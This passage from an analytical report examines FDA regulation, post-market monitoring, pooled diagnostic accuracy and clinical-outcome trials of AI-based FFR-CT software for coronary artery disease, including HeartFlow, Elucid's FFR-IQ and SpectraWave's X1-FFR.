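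Comparing every update with the original model is an important safeguard against small losses in performance adding up. The public summary does not give the real margins, but as a hypothetical example, suppose the original model has a sensitivity of 87% and an update may lose up to three percentage points. If HeartFlow compared each update only with the one before it, five updates could lower sensitivity to 72%. Comparing each one with the original keeps the minimum at 84%.

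The Dice requirement is looser, because the score could fall from 0.8 to just above 0.7 and still pass. In the example above, an algorithm that kept its sensitivity of 87% but had a Dice score of 0.7 would wrongly mark about 620 points as plaque instead of 307. It would probably fail the volume test, since it would overestimate the amount of plaque by nearly half. An algorithm that missed plaque in some places and marked too much in others might still pass that test if the errors canceled out.

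The plan's value also depends on the test data. If HeartFlow tests every update on the same 100 patients, it will have the same problem as it did with reusing the HeartFlowNXT data. New patients would make the tests stronger, but the summary does not specify whether the company has to add any.

The plan does not cover the FFR-CT calculation. If HeartFlow wanted to change how the software estimates the resistance of the small vessels, for example, it would have to decide under the ordinary rules whether it needed a new 510(k). It would have to do the same if it departed from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Selling the changed software without a required submission would be illegal.

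### Elucid's FFR-IQ

Elucid announced the clearance of FFR-IQ, its plaque-based FFR-CT software, in October 2026. According to Hodson (2026), in *FFR-CT Software Gets FDA Clearance*, the company's announcement reported a sensitivity of 92.2% and a specificity of 93.1%, "the highest of any FFR-CT validation study". Hall (2026) repeated both figures in *FDA Clears AI-Enabled FFR-IQ Software for Estimating Fractional Flow Reserve from CCTA*. Neither report specifies whether the figures were calculated per patient or per artery.

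The figures come from the ELUCIDATE study, which Elucid sponsored. Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *ELUCIDATE FFRct Study*, lists 439 participants, all of whom had already had a CT scan and a pressure-wire measurement. WhichTrial's older copy, which has the same title, lists nine sites and an eligibility requirement of at least one narrowing of 30 to 90%.

Using existing records is quicker than recruiting new patients and exposes nobody to an extra procedure. But doctors had already chosen which patients would have both the scan and the wire measurement. They usually have less reason to use a wire when a scan looks clear or an artery is obviously blocked, so the patients in such a study may differ from those who will have FFR-CT in practice. HeartFlowNXT recruited patients before their angiograms, but all were already due to have one, so it had a milder form of the same problem.

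FFR-IQ's figures are about eight percentage points higher than HeartFlow's per-artery figures for version 2.0. That could mean that FFR-IQ is more accurate, but a different mix of arteries could produce a gap of the same size. Imagine one program whose errors have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.07. Its chance of putting an artery on the correct side of 0.80 depends on the true FFR:

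| True FFR | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 99.8% |
| 0.77 | 67% |
| 0.84 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 98% |

In one study, half of the diseased arteries have a true FFR of 0.60 and half have 0.77, while half of the healthy ones have 0.84 and half have 0.95. The program has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 85%. In a second study, 80% of the diseased arteries have a true FFR of 0.60 and 80% of the healthy ones have 0.95. The same program has a sensitivity and specificity of 93%.

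The published information does not show whether this happened in ELUCIDATE. Better scanners could also have helped, since Elucid's study began in September 2023, a decade after HeartFlowNXT finished enrolling. A stricter rule for rejecting poor scans could have helped too. The fairest way to rank the two products would be to run both on the same scans, count the scans each one rejects, and compare their results with the same wire readings.

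HeartFlow's application for version 2.0 shows how misleading comparisons between studies can be. The special controls require a comparison with other diagnostic tests, so the company listed results from published studies that had used the pressure wire as the reference standard. Stress echocardiography had a sensitivity of only 46% in one study, and a type of nuclear scan had sensitivities of 48% and 62% in two others. But the application also cites a meta-analysis, a study that combines earlier results, in which sensitivity was much higher, at 82% for stress echocardiography and 75% for the nuclear scan.

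Measured accuracy also depends on the reference standard, since a test can agree well with an angiogram and less well with a pressure wire. HeartFlow listed sensitivities of 73 to 92% for the nuclear scan with exercise, judged against doctors' visual reading of an angiogram. Elucid and HeartFlow both used the wire, so at least they don't differ in this respect.

### SpectraWave's X1-FFR

SpectraWave's X1-FFR uses AI to trace the arteries in angiograms, then calculates the pressures with a conventional mathematical model. The FDA's clearance documents (2025) describe a comparison with existing pressure-wire measurements from 306 arteries in 285 patients.

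SpectraWave reported how closely X1-FFR agreed with the wire, not its sensitivity and specificity. The average difference between the two measurements was 0.00, and the 95% limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, were −0.12 to 0.12. If X1-FFR gives 0.78, the wire might therefore read anything from about 0.66 to 0.90.

An average difference of zero is good, but the software could still, for example, read too high in severely narrowed arteries and too low in mildly narrowed ones, because those errors would cancel out. The average FFR in the study was 0.82, so many of the arteries were probably close to the cut-off. The public summary does not include sensitivity and specificity, which would have shown how often the software put arteries on the wrong side of that cut-off.

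The FDA reviewed X1-FFR under a different regulation from the one for HeartFlow's FFR-CT. The application describes the product as coronary vascular simulation software, which sounds much like the device type created for HeartFlow. But its predicate was Pie Medical's CAAS Workstation, a program for reading angiograms, so the FDA classified it with angiographic X-ray systems. The special controls for HeartFlow's device type require makers to characterize sensitivity and specificity across the range of measurements. Those controls do not apply to products under the X-ray regulation, although the FDA may have asked for data on X1-FFR that the public summary leaves out.

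The predicate workstation does much more than X1-FFR. Its functions include measuring the movement of the heart wall, reconstructing arteries in three dimensions and making stents easier to see. SpectraWave argued that the two products were equivalent in use because X1-FFR's uses were identical to some that the FDA had already cleared for the workstation. Equivalence in use does not require the two programs to give the same FFR for the same artery.

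That distinction matters when a related product has better clinical evidence. 2 Minute Medicine's *Angiography-derived vessel fractional flow reserve (vFFR) was noninferior to pressure wire–based fractional* (2026) describes LIPSIA-STRATEGY, a randomized trial in patients with intermediate narrowings. Treatment guided by CAAS vFFR, which works from angiograms as X1-FFR does, was non-inferior to treatment guided by a pressure wire. The trial did not test X1-FFR, though X1-FFR's predicate shares the CAAS name. To claim a similar result, SpectraWave would need its own trial or evidence that the two programs agree closely in the same arteries.

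### Adverse event reports and recalls

The FDA continues to oversee a device after clearing it. Its letters to HeartFlow and SpectraWave remind both companies that they must report adverse events and investigate and correct quality problems. Under 21 CFR part 803, a manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily.

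If a product has a defect that violates the law, the company may have to recall it. For software, a recall is more likely to mean installing a corrected version, warning hospitals, and perhaps reanalyzing old cases than taking the product back. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes, and class I is for defects that could well cause serious harm or death.

This system works best when someone can see the failure. Hospital staff may notice and complain if software sends one patient's report to another patient's doctor, labels the wrong artery or stops working. They are less likely to notice a wrong FFR-CT value, because it looks like a correct one.

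If a patient with a flow-limiting narrowing gets a falsely normal result, the doctor may prescribe drugs and send the patient home without the pressure-wire measurement that could reveal the error. If the patient has a heart attack a year later, another hospital may treat it, and its doctors may not know about the FFR-CT analysis. Even if they do, they cannot be sure that the software was wrong, because the narrowing may have worsened since the scan or the heart attack may have come from a ruptured plaque that did not limit flow.

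False positives are easier to discover because the next step is often an angiogram with a pressure wire. But if the wire reads 0.86, the doctor will probably treat the FFR-CT result as the kind of false alarm the label warns about, not as a malfunction. Unless the procedure injures the patient, the doctor has little reason to report anything.

The software could make many errors even if it works as well as it did in trials. Given the sensitivity and specificity reported in HeartFlowNXT, about 3% of negative results would be wrong at a clinic where 15% of patients have a flow-limiting narrowing. Among 100,000 patients with negative results, about 3,000 would have a missed narrowing. Finding only a handful of reports in a database would not disprove this estimate.

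In its January 2016 application, HeartFlow stated that neither its studies nor commercial use had raised new safety issues, and that it had not withdrawn the product from any foreign market over safety or effectiveness. This is some evidence against frequent, obvious failures, but it is of very little use for estimating how often the software gave patients the wrong result.

### Monitoring for a loss of accuracy

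HeartFlow freezes its algorithms before release, but a frozen algorithm can still become less accurate as the conditions of its use change. A hospital may buy a scanner that produces sharper or noisier images, or give nitrates less carefully before scans. Doctors may start ordering the test for patients with more calcium in their arteries. HeartFlow's process also changes as automated checks take over work that analysts used to do.

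A company can watch for some warning signs without knowing any patient's true FFR. It can track how many scans fail the quality check, how much analysts correct the tracings, and whether the share of positive results changes at a hospital. HeartFlow also processes some cases twice, which can reveal inconsistency. None of these checks measures accuracy directly. For example, the share of positive results could also rise because a hospital's patients are sicker.

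Comparing the software with wire readings from everyday practice seems the obvious solution, but doctors mostly use the wire in patients with a positive FFR-CT result. Suppose the software in the report's first invented example analyzes 1,000 patients. Doctors then use the wire in everyone with a positive result but in only one in ten of those with a negative result:

| | All 1,000 patients | Patients with a wire reading |
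|---|---|---|
| Narrowings found | 360 | 360 |
| Narrowings missed | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 120 | 120 |
| Correctly cleared | 480 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| Specificity | 80% | 29% |

The available data make the software look almost perfect at finding disease and very poor at ruling it out, even though the software has not changed. If doctors had chosen one in ten of the negative patients at random for further testing, statisticians could correct the figures by counting each of those patients ten times. In practice, doctors choose the patients who worry them most, so the correction would also have to account for symptoms and other test results.

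The special controls for HeartFlow's device type do not require the maker to monitor accuracy after sale, but those the FDA wrote in May 2026 for Cardiosense's pressure-estimating software do. The agency's draft guidance on AI devices only recommends monitoring for drift. For FFR-CT, a useful monitoring program would have to follow patients with negative results for years and record who later had a heart attack or needed a stent. HeartFlow would need help from hospitals and insurers, because its analysis ends when it sends the report to the doctor.

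## Diagnostic accuracy in studies after clearance

Adverse event reports rarely reveal a wrong FFR-CT value, so the best evidence on accuracy since 2014 comes from studies that compared FFR-CT with other measurements in the same patients. Most compare FFR-CT values with pressure-wire readings. Some also compare a competing test, such as a nuclear scan, with the wire. A few record doctors' decisions before and after they see the FFR-CT result, and only this design can show whether FFR-CT helps doctors.

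### The software against the pressure wire

*Agreement of Fractional Flow Reserve Estimated by Computed Tomography* (Faulder, Prematunga and colleagues, 2024) is the largest collection of comparisons with pressure-wire measurements. It covers 43 studies, 5,236 patients and 7,291 arteries, with software from several suppliers. The researchers recovered 5,883 pairs of measurements by reading individual values off the studies' scatterplots, rather than averaging each study's published accuracy.

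In those arteries, FFR-CT had a sensitivity of 81%, a specificity of 83% and an accuracy of 82%. FFR-CT values averaged only 0.01 lower than wire measurements, but the 95% limits of agreement ran from −0.23 to 0.21. An FFR-CT value of 0.78 is therefore compatible with a wire measurement from 0.57 to about 1.

Several things could bias these figures. Every pair comes from an artery in which both measurements succeeded, so failed scans do not lower the software's measured accuracy. In 15 of the 18 studies of HeartFlow's product and 7 of the 12 studies of Siemens's, authors had close ties to the maker, such as jobs, grants or other financial interests, which Faulder and colleagues warn may have inflated accuracy. Their own method may have lowered the figures because it missed overlapping dots on the scatterplots, mostly where the two tests agreed best.

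Accuracy barely changed with the year of publication or the number of detector rows in the scanner. This is a little surprising because makers have spent a decade improving their software, but later studies may have included arteries that were harder to assess.

Individual studies can show much higher accuracy than the average. *Diagnostic Performance of CT FFR* reports on the CT-FFR-CHINA trial, which tested a different flow-simulation program in 317 patients and found a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 90.4%. Ordinary CT reading had a specificity of 37%, about the same as in HeartFlowNXT, so nothing obvious suggests that the Chinese patients were easier to classify. The program may be more accurate than the one used in HeartFlowNXT, but the two trials had different patients.

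### Readings near the cut-off

In *The diagnostic performance of machine learning-based FFRCT for coronary artery disease*, Lian and Zhang (2025) set out to calculate pooled sensitivity and specificity for machine-learning versions of FFRCT. These figures average over all readings, so a doctor can't tell from them alone how far to trust a single reading.

The 2017 systematic review by Cook and colleagues sorted 908 arteries by FFR-CT value. Overall accuracy was 81.9%, according to *Emerging quantitative CCTA imaging biomarkers for cardiovascular risk stratification*. Accuracy was 98% for readings above 0.90 and 86% for readings below 0.60, but only about 46% for readings between 0.70 and 0.80. Every reading in that last range counts as positive, so more than half of them were false positives. HeartFlow's error table implies a similar chance of error for a reading of 0.78.

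Faulder and colleagues also found that accuracy was lowest for readings between 0.70 and 0.80, but their figure was 67%. Part of the difference may arise because early HeartFlow versions tended to read low, whereas the newer collection, which covers a wider mix of products, had almost no average bias. Even in the newer collection, accuracy reached 80% only for readings below 0.64 or above 0.85, and 90% only for readings below 0.49 or above 0.90.

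High FFR-CT readings are the most useful. Of the 1,374 arteries with an FFR-CT above 0.90, 91 (6.6%) had a flow-limiting narrowing, and half of those 91 had a wire reading of 0.76 or higher. Faulder and colleagues conclude that doctors could consider putting off an invasive angiogram in patients with high FFR-CT readings.

The uncertain range differs between products. In *A stepwise strategy integrating dynamic stress CT myocardial perfusion*, a deep-learning program's readings averaged 0.03 higher than the wire's. Doctors could have been at least 95% sure of a result only if the reading was below 0.76 or above 0.86. Much of the range between those limits is above 0.80, so a nominally normal reading of 0.82 would need further checking. The study had few wire measurements, so its exact limits may not hold elsewhere.

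HeartFlow responds to the threshold problem by treating FFR-CT as a continuous measure. *What is now proved was once only imagined*, the company's statement about the use of its software in the National Health Service (NHS), cites Danish registry data in which patients' risk rose as their FFR-CT fell. On this view, a small difference between two measurements is hardly an error, even if they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

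That defense is fair for some of the errors, but many were not borderline. In the pooled data, the 459 false negatives from FFR-CT had a median wire reading of 0.75, so about half were at or below the bottom of the usual grey zone. The 588 false positives had a median of 0.86.

The number of patients a method misclassifies can be a poor guide to the size of its errors. *Developing a non-invasive diagnostic framework for the fractional flow reserve quantification* (2026) compares HeartFlow's values and those from the researchers' own method with wire readings in 12 patients. HeartFlow's values were off by 0.10 on average, and the new method's by less than 0.03. Yet HeartFlow misclassified three patients at the 0.80 cutoff, and the new method misclassified four. HeartFlow's largest error, a reading of 0.65 where the wire gave 0.29, was not a misclassification because both values are below the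 cutoff. The new method's reading of 0.801 was a misclassification because the wire gave 0.79. Twelve patients are far too few to rank the methods, and the researchers were testing their own method.

### PACIFIC and the scans left out

The best-known comparison with other tests is *Comparison of coronary computed tomography angiography, fractional flow reserve, and perfusion imaging* (Driessen et al., 2019), which analyzed 208 patients from the PACIFIC trial with suspected stable coronary disease. Each had a CT scan and two nuclear scans, positron emission tomography (PET) and single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT), which use a radioactive tracer to show how well blood reaches the heart muscle. Doctors then routinely used the pressure wire in all three main arteries. This avoided a common weakness of such studies, measuring only the arteries that already look suspicious.

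HeartFlow analyzed the stored scans later. Its software gave values for 505 of 612 arteries (83%), and for every artery in only 157 of the 208 patients (75%). The table shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), with and without the arteries and patients that the software could not fully analyze.

| | FFR-CT | Ordinary CT | PET |
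|---|---|---|---|
| Arteries with an FFR-CT value | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| All arteries | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Patients with complete FFR-CT results | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| All patients | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

When unusable scans were excluded, FFR-CT was the best test for individual arteries and about as good as PET for whole patients. When all patients were included, PET was clearly better for whole patients, and the advantage of FFR-CT over ordinary CT reading in individual arteries was small enough to be due to chance. SPECT performed worst in the whole-patient comparisons.

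The analysis of all patients better reflects a doctor's situation, because a doctor who orders a CT scan does not know in advance whether the software can use it. The American College of Cardiology's *CCTA, FFR, and Perfusion PET for Ischemia Diagnosis* (2019), a critical summary of the study, advises readers to look only at the all-patient results and argues that leaving out a quarter of the patients substantially inflates the software's accuracy. Driessen and colleagues reported both analyses and limited their favorable conclusion to scans that the software could evaluate.

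PACIFIC's 25% rejection rate is probably too high for a hospital today. Triantafyllis and colleagues report rates of 2.9% to 13% across studies. PACIFIC's figure also includes patients with even one artery missing from the results, for whom a partial result might still have been useful. The scans date from 2012 to 2014, according to *Artificial intelligence-guided quantitative coronary CT assessment to rule-in or rule-out myocardial ischaemia*, and newer scanners should produce fewer failures. The objection is weaker at a 10% rejection rate, but it still applies.

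Even among the 157 patients with complete results, specificity was only 63%, compared with 86% for individual arteries. The difference is mostly arithmetic. A patient counts as positive if any one artery does, so a healthy patient has three chances of a false alarm. If the errors were independent, the chance that all three arteries would come out clear is

0.86³ ≈ 0.64

Sensitivity rose to 96% for the same reason. FFR-CT was correct in 78% of these patients and PET in 88%. A study that reports results only by artery can therefore mislead readers about how many healthy people would be sent for an angiogram based on the software.

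The American College of Cardiology also objects that, as in DeFACTO, HeartFlow's laboratory knew where in each artery the doctors had placed the wire, although not the wire's reading. Pressure falls along an artery, so a doctor who reads the value too far downstream will get a lower number and more false positives. *Comparison of diagnostic performance in on-site based CT-derived fractional flow reserve measurements* notes that the field had not agreed where doctors should take the reading when there is no wire measurement.

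### Other head-to-head comparisons

CT perfusion is a closer alternative to FFR-CT than PET is, because it uses the same scanner. It tracks contrast dye into the heart muscle while a drug makes the heart work harder. In *Stress computed tomography perfusion versus fractional flow reserve* (2019), adding FFR-CT to an ordinary CT reading raised the per-patient area under the curve from 0.90 to 0.94, and adding CT perfusion raised it to 0.93. The two results did not differ significantly. FFR-CT has the practical advantage of needing no second scan or stress drug.

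*CT Myocardial Perfusion and CT-FFR versus Invasive FFR* (2024) included patients with chest pain whom doctors at nine centers had referred for an invasive angiogram. The hospitals ran the FFR-CT software themselves. According to AuntMinnieEurope, 47% of the 105 patients had a flow-limiting narrowing, and only specificity differed significantly between ordinary CT reading and the more elaborate methods. This matches the earlier HeartFlowNXT study, where the software's only benefit was fewer false alarms.

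Direct comparisons between FFR-CT products are rarer and smaller. *Invasive fractional-flow-reserve prediction by coronary CT angiography using artificial intelligence* tested a flow simulation and a deep-learning program on the same 39 narrowings of intermediate severity, 11 of which were flow-limiting when measured with a pressure wire. The deep-learning program found 10 of the 11 and raised 5 false alarms, while the simulation found 9 and raised 7. Both programs gave a result for every narrowing, so rejected scans did not distort the comparison, but the deep-learning program classified only three more narrowings correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

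### Calcium and patients missing from the trials

Triantafyllis and colleagues report lower accuracy in heavily calcified arteries, where glare from the calcium can make the channel look too narrow.

Calcium also makes a scan more likely to fail the quality check, so it affects a study's results in two ways. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have heavy calcium, and that the software is right in 60% of those patients and 85% of the rest. If it analyzes everyone, it is right in 80 patients. If it rejects the 20 with heavy calcium, its reported accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but only 68 patients get a correct answer. The stricter policy may well be safer, but products with different rejection rates are hard to compare by accuracy alone.

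Consistent results would not rule out this problem. Iraqi, Mortensen and colleagues (2025), in *Good FFRCT Test-Retest Reproducibility*, stress that high image quality is important for getting the same value twice, but a calcium deposit that makes an artery look too narrow may do so on both scans.

Faulder and colleagues found two studies of patients with a recent heart attack, in which accuracy was 70% (confidence interval 63% to 78%). The likely cause is that a heart attack can impair the small vessels' response to adenosine for up to six months, while the software assumes a normal response. If so, HeartFlowNXT's 30-day exclusion may have been too short for some patients. Wire measurements may also be unreliable soon after a heart attack, so part of the disagreement may not be due to software error.

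Accuracy was 84% in people with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but this figure comes from two studies that had only 63 and 60 patients and used different methods. A quarter to a half of people with this condition also have coronary disease, so a scan that spared them a catheter would be useful.

The pooled data do little to fill the other gaps that HeartFlowNXT left. Around 70% of the patients were men, and most were older adults. Faulder and colleagues could not compare accuracy by sex, race or body weight because the scatterplots they used did not show these details for each patient.

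### Prevalence and the English audit

With HeartFlowNXT's per-patient sensitivity of 86.3% and specificity of 78.7%, 1,000 patients would get these results, depending on how common disease is among them:

| | 31% have a flow-limiting narrowing | 10% have one |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowings found | 268 | 86 |
| Narrowings missed | 42 | 14 |
| False alarms | 147 | 192 |
| Correctly cleared | 543 | 708 |
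| Positive results that are right | 65% | 31% |
| Negative results that are right | 93% | 98% |

In HeartFlowNXT, 31% of patients had a flow-limiting narrowing, but the share might be nearer to 10% in a clinic that sends most people with chest pain for a CT scan. If that clinic sent every patient with a positive FFR-CT for an angiogram, about two out of three of them would turn out to have no flow-limiting narrowing.

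A shortcut uses odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the likelihood ratio:

LR = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.863 / 0.213 ≈ 4.05

At 10% prevalence, the odds of disease before the test are 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by the positive likelihood ratio of 4.05 gives odds of 0.45 after a positive result, which is a 31% probability of disease. Low prevalence also lowers the share of positive results that are correct for products with better reported accuracy. In CT-FFR-CHINA, where half of the patients had disease, 91% of positive results were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity at 10% prevalence, about 51% would be correct.

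The NHS in England paid centrally for FFR-CT analysis for three years, which allowed a large test of it in ordinary care. *The use and efficacy of FFR-CT* (Mittal, Hothi and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of 2,298 scans from 12 centers. Only 49% of positive results and 76% of negative results agreed with the pressure wire. NICE (2021) had reviewed its guidance two years earlier and kept its support for the software, which it describes in that guidance as having "a high level of diagnostic accuracy".

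The audit's low figures cover only patients in whom doctors went on to use the wire. The 76% is probably too low, because doctors seldom use the wire after a normal FFR-CT unless something else worries them. The 49% may also be too low, if doctors went straight to a stent when the angiogram showed an obvious blockage and used the wire only in doubtful cases.

HeartFlowNXT's likelihood ratios imply that about 19% of patients would need to have disease for 49% of positive results to be right, but about 64% would need to have it for only 76% of negative results to be right. No single group of patients fits both figures. Either doctors chose very different patients for the wire after positive and negative results, or the software was less accurate than in the trial. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

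The centers also used the test more widely than NICE recommended. Stable chest pain was the main symptom in 77% of patients, and only 40% had a narrowing of 50 to 69%, the range for which the guidance intended FFR-CT. Some of the disappointing results may therefore reflect how doctors chose patients.

Over an average of 17 months, 46 patients died or had a nonfatal heart attack, and an FFR-CT of 0.80 or lower did not predict which patients would. In its statement about the NHS program, HeartFlow cited a larger study in which patients with a reading of 0.50 or lower had three times the heart attack risk of those with normal readings. It did not address the audit's predictive values. Both findings can be true, because the larger study compared very low readings with normal ones, while the audit compared all patients at or below 0.80 with all those above it and had few events. Neither result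 measures how well FFR-CT agrees with pressure-wire measurements.

### Doctors with and without the software

Very few studies have compared doctors with and without the FFR-CT result, and the main ones measured changes in the doctors' plans rather than the accuracy of their diagnoses.

In the FFR-CT RIPCORD study, which Zagoudis (2016) describes, three experienced cardiologists looked at CT scans from 200 patients with stable chest pain. They agreed on drugs, stents or bypass surgery for each patient, then saw the FFR-CT analysis and decided again. The plan changed for 36% of patients. In the ADVANCE registry, which followed the use of FFR-CT in practice, it changed for 66.9%, according to *Fractional Flow Reserve from Coronary CT*.

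Those percentages show that doctors take the result seriously, but not that the new plans were better, because an inaccurate test that doctors trusted could change just as many plans. A change in 36% of 200 patients is 72 changes. If 50 of them corrected a mistake and 22 introduced one, the software improved decisions for a net 28 patients. If 36 corrected a mistake and 36 introduced one, there was no net improvement, yet the percentage of changed plans would be the same.

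Graby, Metters and colleagues used a more realistic set of patients in *Real-world clinical and cost analysis of CT coronary angiography*. They took consecutive NHS scans from late 2018 that showed at least one narrowing of 25% or more. A team of heart specialists first made its decisions without the FFR-CT values, so the study can show what the software added to the scan and the patient's history, which HeartFlowNXT could not. It does not show which decision was right when two decisions conflicted.

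Doctors' judgment also affects which patients get the test. RSNA's *Putting CT Fractional Flow Reserve to the Real-World Test* reports a study that found FFR-CT worked best when the doctor reading the scan chose whether to order it, rather than when it was used on everyone. Accuracy figures from trials that analyzed every patient may therefore be a poor guide to its value when doctors order it selectively.

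A direct test would ask doctors which patients have a flow-limiting narrowing, once with the FFR-CT result and once without, and compare both answers with pressure-wire measurements. The test might not need new catheter procedures, because PACIFIC already has CT scans and pressure-wire readings from three arteries for 208 people. Researchers could show those scans to doctors who have never seen the results.

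## Whether using the models improves care and outcomes

Even if doctors diagnose better with FFR-CT, patients gain only if the result changes a decision and the new decision is better than the old one. As a rough rule,

change in average risk = share of patients whose treatment changes × average effect of that change

In the English study described below, about 1.2% of patients scanned for chest pain had a heart attack within two years. If the software changed treatment for one patient in ten, mostly sicker ones, and lowered their risk by two percentage points, the risk across all patients would fall by 0.2 points, to 1.0%. A trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

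In stable coronary disease, the second step is harder. *Fractional flow reserve derived from computed tomography coronary angiography* (Curzen et al., 2021) cites the ISCHEMIA trial, in which adding stents or bypass surgery to good drug treatment relieved chest pain but did not improve prognosis. Software that picked exactly the right patients for stents might therefore prevent few deaths. A scan can also help by revealing plaque that doctors then treat with drugs. In the SCOT-HEART trial, patients who had a coronary CT scan in addition to routine care had fewer coronary deaths and heart attacks over five years. But an ordinary CT scan already shows the plaque, so FFR-CT probably adds little to this benefit.

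FFR-CT could still spare people a catheter procedure or save money, and most of its trials were designed to measure effects of that kind.

### Catheter procedures and costs

PLATFORM, the earliest of the main studies, compared usual care with a CT scan, plus FFR-CT where needed, in 584 patients with suspected coronary disease. It was not randomized. The researchers enrolled the usual-care group first, then the CT group. The effect was largest among patients whose doctors had already planned an invasive angiogram. Doctors cancelled 61% of those angiograms after seeing the CT and FFR-CT results, and none of the patients whose angiograms were cancelled had an adverse clinical event in the following year, according to *Addition of FFRct in the diagnostic pathway*. Skalidis and colleagues report a 33% cost saving in this group.

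An angiogram found no obstructed artery in 73% of the usual-care patients with a planned angiogram, but in only 12% of those in the FFR-CT group. The review *Non-invasive physiological assessment of coronary artery obstruction on coronary computed tomography angiography* presents both figures as shares of the angiograms performed, but the 12% is a share of all patients in the FFR-CT group. Only 39% of that group had an angiogram, and about 31% of those who did had no obstructed artery. That is still a large improvement, but the FFR-CT group had a CT scan first, while the usual-care patients went straight to an angiogram. Much of the benefit may have come from the scan, not the software.

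The FORECAST trial (Curzen et al.) randomly assigned 1,400 patients with stable chest pain at 11 British centers to two groups. One group had a CT scan first, followed by FFR-CT if the scan showed a narrowing of at least 40% in an artery large enough to treat. The other group had the local clinic's usual tests. HeartFlow paid for the trial but had no role in running or analyzing it.

The results influenced which patients doctors chose for an angiogram. Doctors performed one in 49 of 52 patients with an FFR-CT value between 0.50 and 0.70, 39 of 56 with a value from 0.71 to 0.80, and 4 of 94 with a higher value. Over nine months, 136 patients in the FFR-CT group had an angiogram, 22% fewer than the 175 in the standard group. The FFR-CT group also had about half as many angiograms that showed no obstruction (30, compared with 62).

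However, FORECAST did not achieve its main goal of reducing costs. Average heart-related costs were £1,605 in the FFR-CT group and £1,491 in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chest pain and quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

Before each patient was randomized, doctors had recorded which test they would order under standard care. Splitting the results by that choice helps to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the scan:

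| Test planned under standard care | Had an angiogram, FFR-CT group | Had an angiogram, standard group | Average cost, FFR-CT and standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive angiogram | 29 of 46 (63%) | 46 of 48 (96%) | £3,702 and £3,958 |
| Stress test | 29 of 200 (15%) | 43 of 193 (22%) | £1,297 and £1,392 |
| CT scan | 78 of 453 (17%) | 86 of 459 (19%) | £1,527 and £1,272 |

Of the 39 patients who avoided an angiogram, 31 come from the first two rows, where a CT scan replaced a different test. In the third row, both groups were due to have a CT scan, so FFR-CT was the main difference between them. It made little difference to the number of angiograms in that row, and costs were £255 higher per patient. This row best represents a clinic that already scans most people with chest pain. Curzen and colleagues suggest that such clinics might reserve FFR-CT for patients whose symptoms persist despite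 drugs, and run the analysis on those patients' existing CT scans.

PRECISE, a randomized trial with 2,103 patients, tested a strategy that combined deferring tests for patients at minimal risk with giving the rest a CT scan, plus FFR-CT where needed. The comparison group had the usual stress tests or angiograms. The main endpoint combined deaths, heart attacks and angiograms that found no obstruction. Within about a year, one of these occurred in 4.2% of patients under the new strategy and 11.3% under usual testing.

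Nearly all of the difference between those two numbers came from angiograms that found no obstruction (2.6% under the new strategy against 10.2%), so it does not show that the strategy saved lives. Deaths and heart attacks were slightly more common under the new strategy (1.7% against 1.1%), but that difference was not statistically significant. PRECISE also cannot show how much FFR-CT contributed, because deferring tests in low-risk patients avoids some angiograms without any software.

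TARGET, a Chinese trial, comes closer to isolating the software's effect. All 1,216 patients had already had a CT scan showing a narrowing of 30 to 90%. Half then had FFR-CT, run at the hospital by a machine-learning program, and half had standard care. In the FFR-CT group, 421 patients had an angiogram, compared with 483 in the standard-care group. The angiogram found no obstruction or led to no treatment in 28% of those FFR-CT patients, compared with 46% of those who had standard care.

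This endpoint counts an angiogram as useful whenever the doctor treats what it shows, even if the treatment doesn't help. In TARGET, more patients in the FFR-CT group received a stent or bypass surgery (50% against 43%), but major cardiac events were about equally common in both groups after a year. The trial is good evidence that FFR-CT can reduce the number of angiograms in people with a known narrowing, but it provides no evidence that the extra stents and operations made patients healthier.

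### FFR-CT across the English health service

The largest study, FISH&CHIPS, drew on the rollout of an NHS program that paid centrally for HeartFlow's analysis, FFR-CT. In *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes*, Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues (2025) compared all 35,688 patients who had a coronary CT scan at 27 hospitals before FFR-CT became available there with all 54,865 scanned afterward. HeartFlow employees were among the authors. Only 7,863 patients in the later group (14%) had the analysis, so the group totals dilute any effect on them.

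Over two years, the share of patients who had an angiogram fell from 16.0% to 14.9%, and the share whose angiogram led to no stent or surgery fell from 8.7% to 7.3%. If FFR-CT caused the whole drop in angiograms, doctors avoided one for about every 13 analyses. The true effect may be smaller, because angiograms were already becoming less common in England before the program.

Other heart tests, such as stress scans, fell from 189 to 167 per 1,000 patients. But doctors also ordered about 143 FFR-CT analyses per 1,000 patients, so the total number of tests rose. Fairbairn and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that patients do not experience FFR-CT as another test, since it uses a scan they have already had. That is more convenient for patients, but a health service still has to pay for each analysis.

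Death rates were 3.2% before and 2.9% after, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age and other illnesses (hazard ratio 1.00, where 1 means equal risk; 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.08).

Unadjusted heart attack rates were close in the two periods, at 1.2% and 1.3%, but after adjustment the risk was 18% higher in the period with FFR-CT (confidence interval 5% to 34%). A second analysis, which matched similar patients from the two periods, found no significant difference. Fairbairn and colleagues point out that the later group spent more of its follow-up in the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have raised the number of heart attacks. They conclude that FFR-CT was safe, with no difference in heart attacks, but the adjusted result is less reassuring than that.

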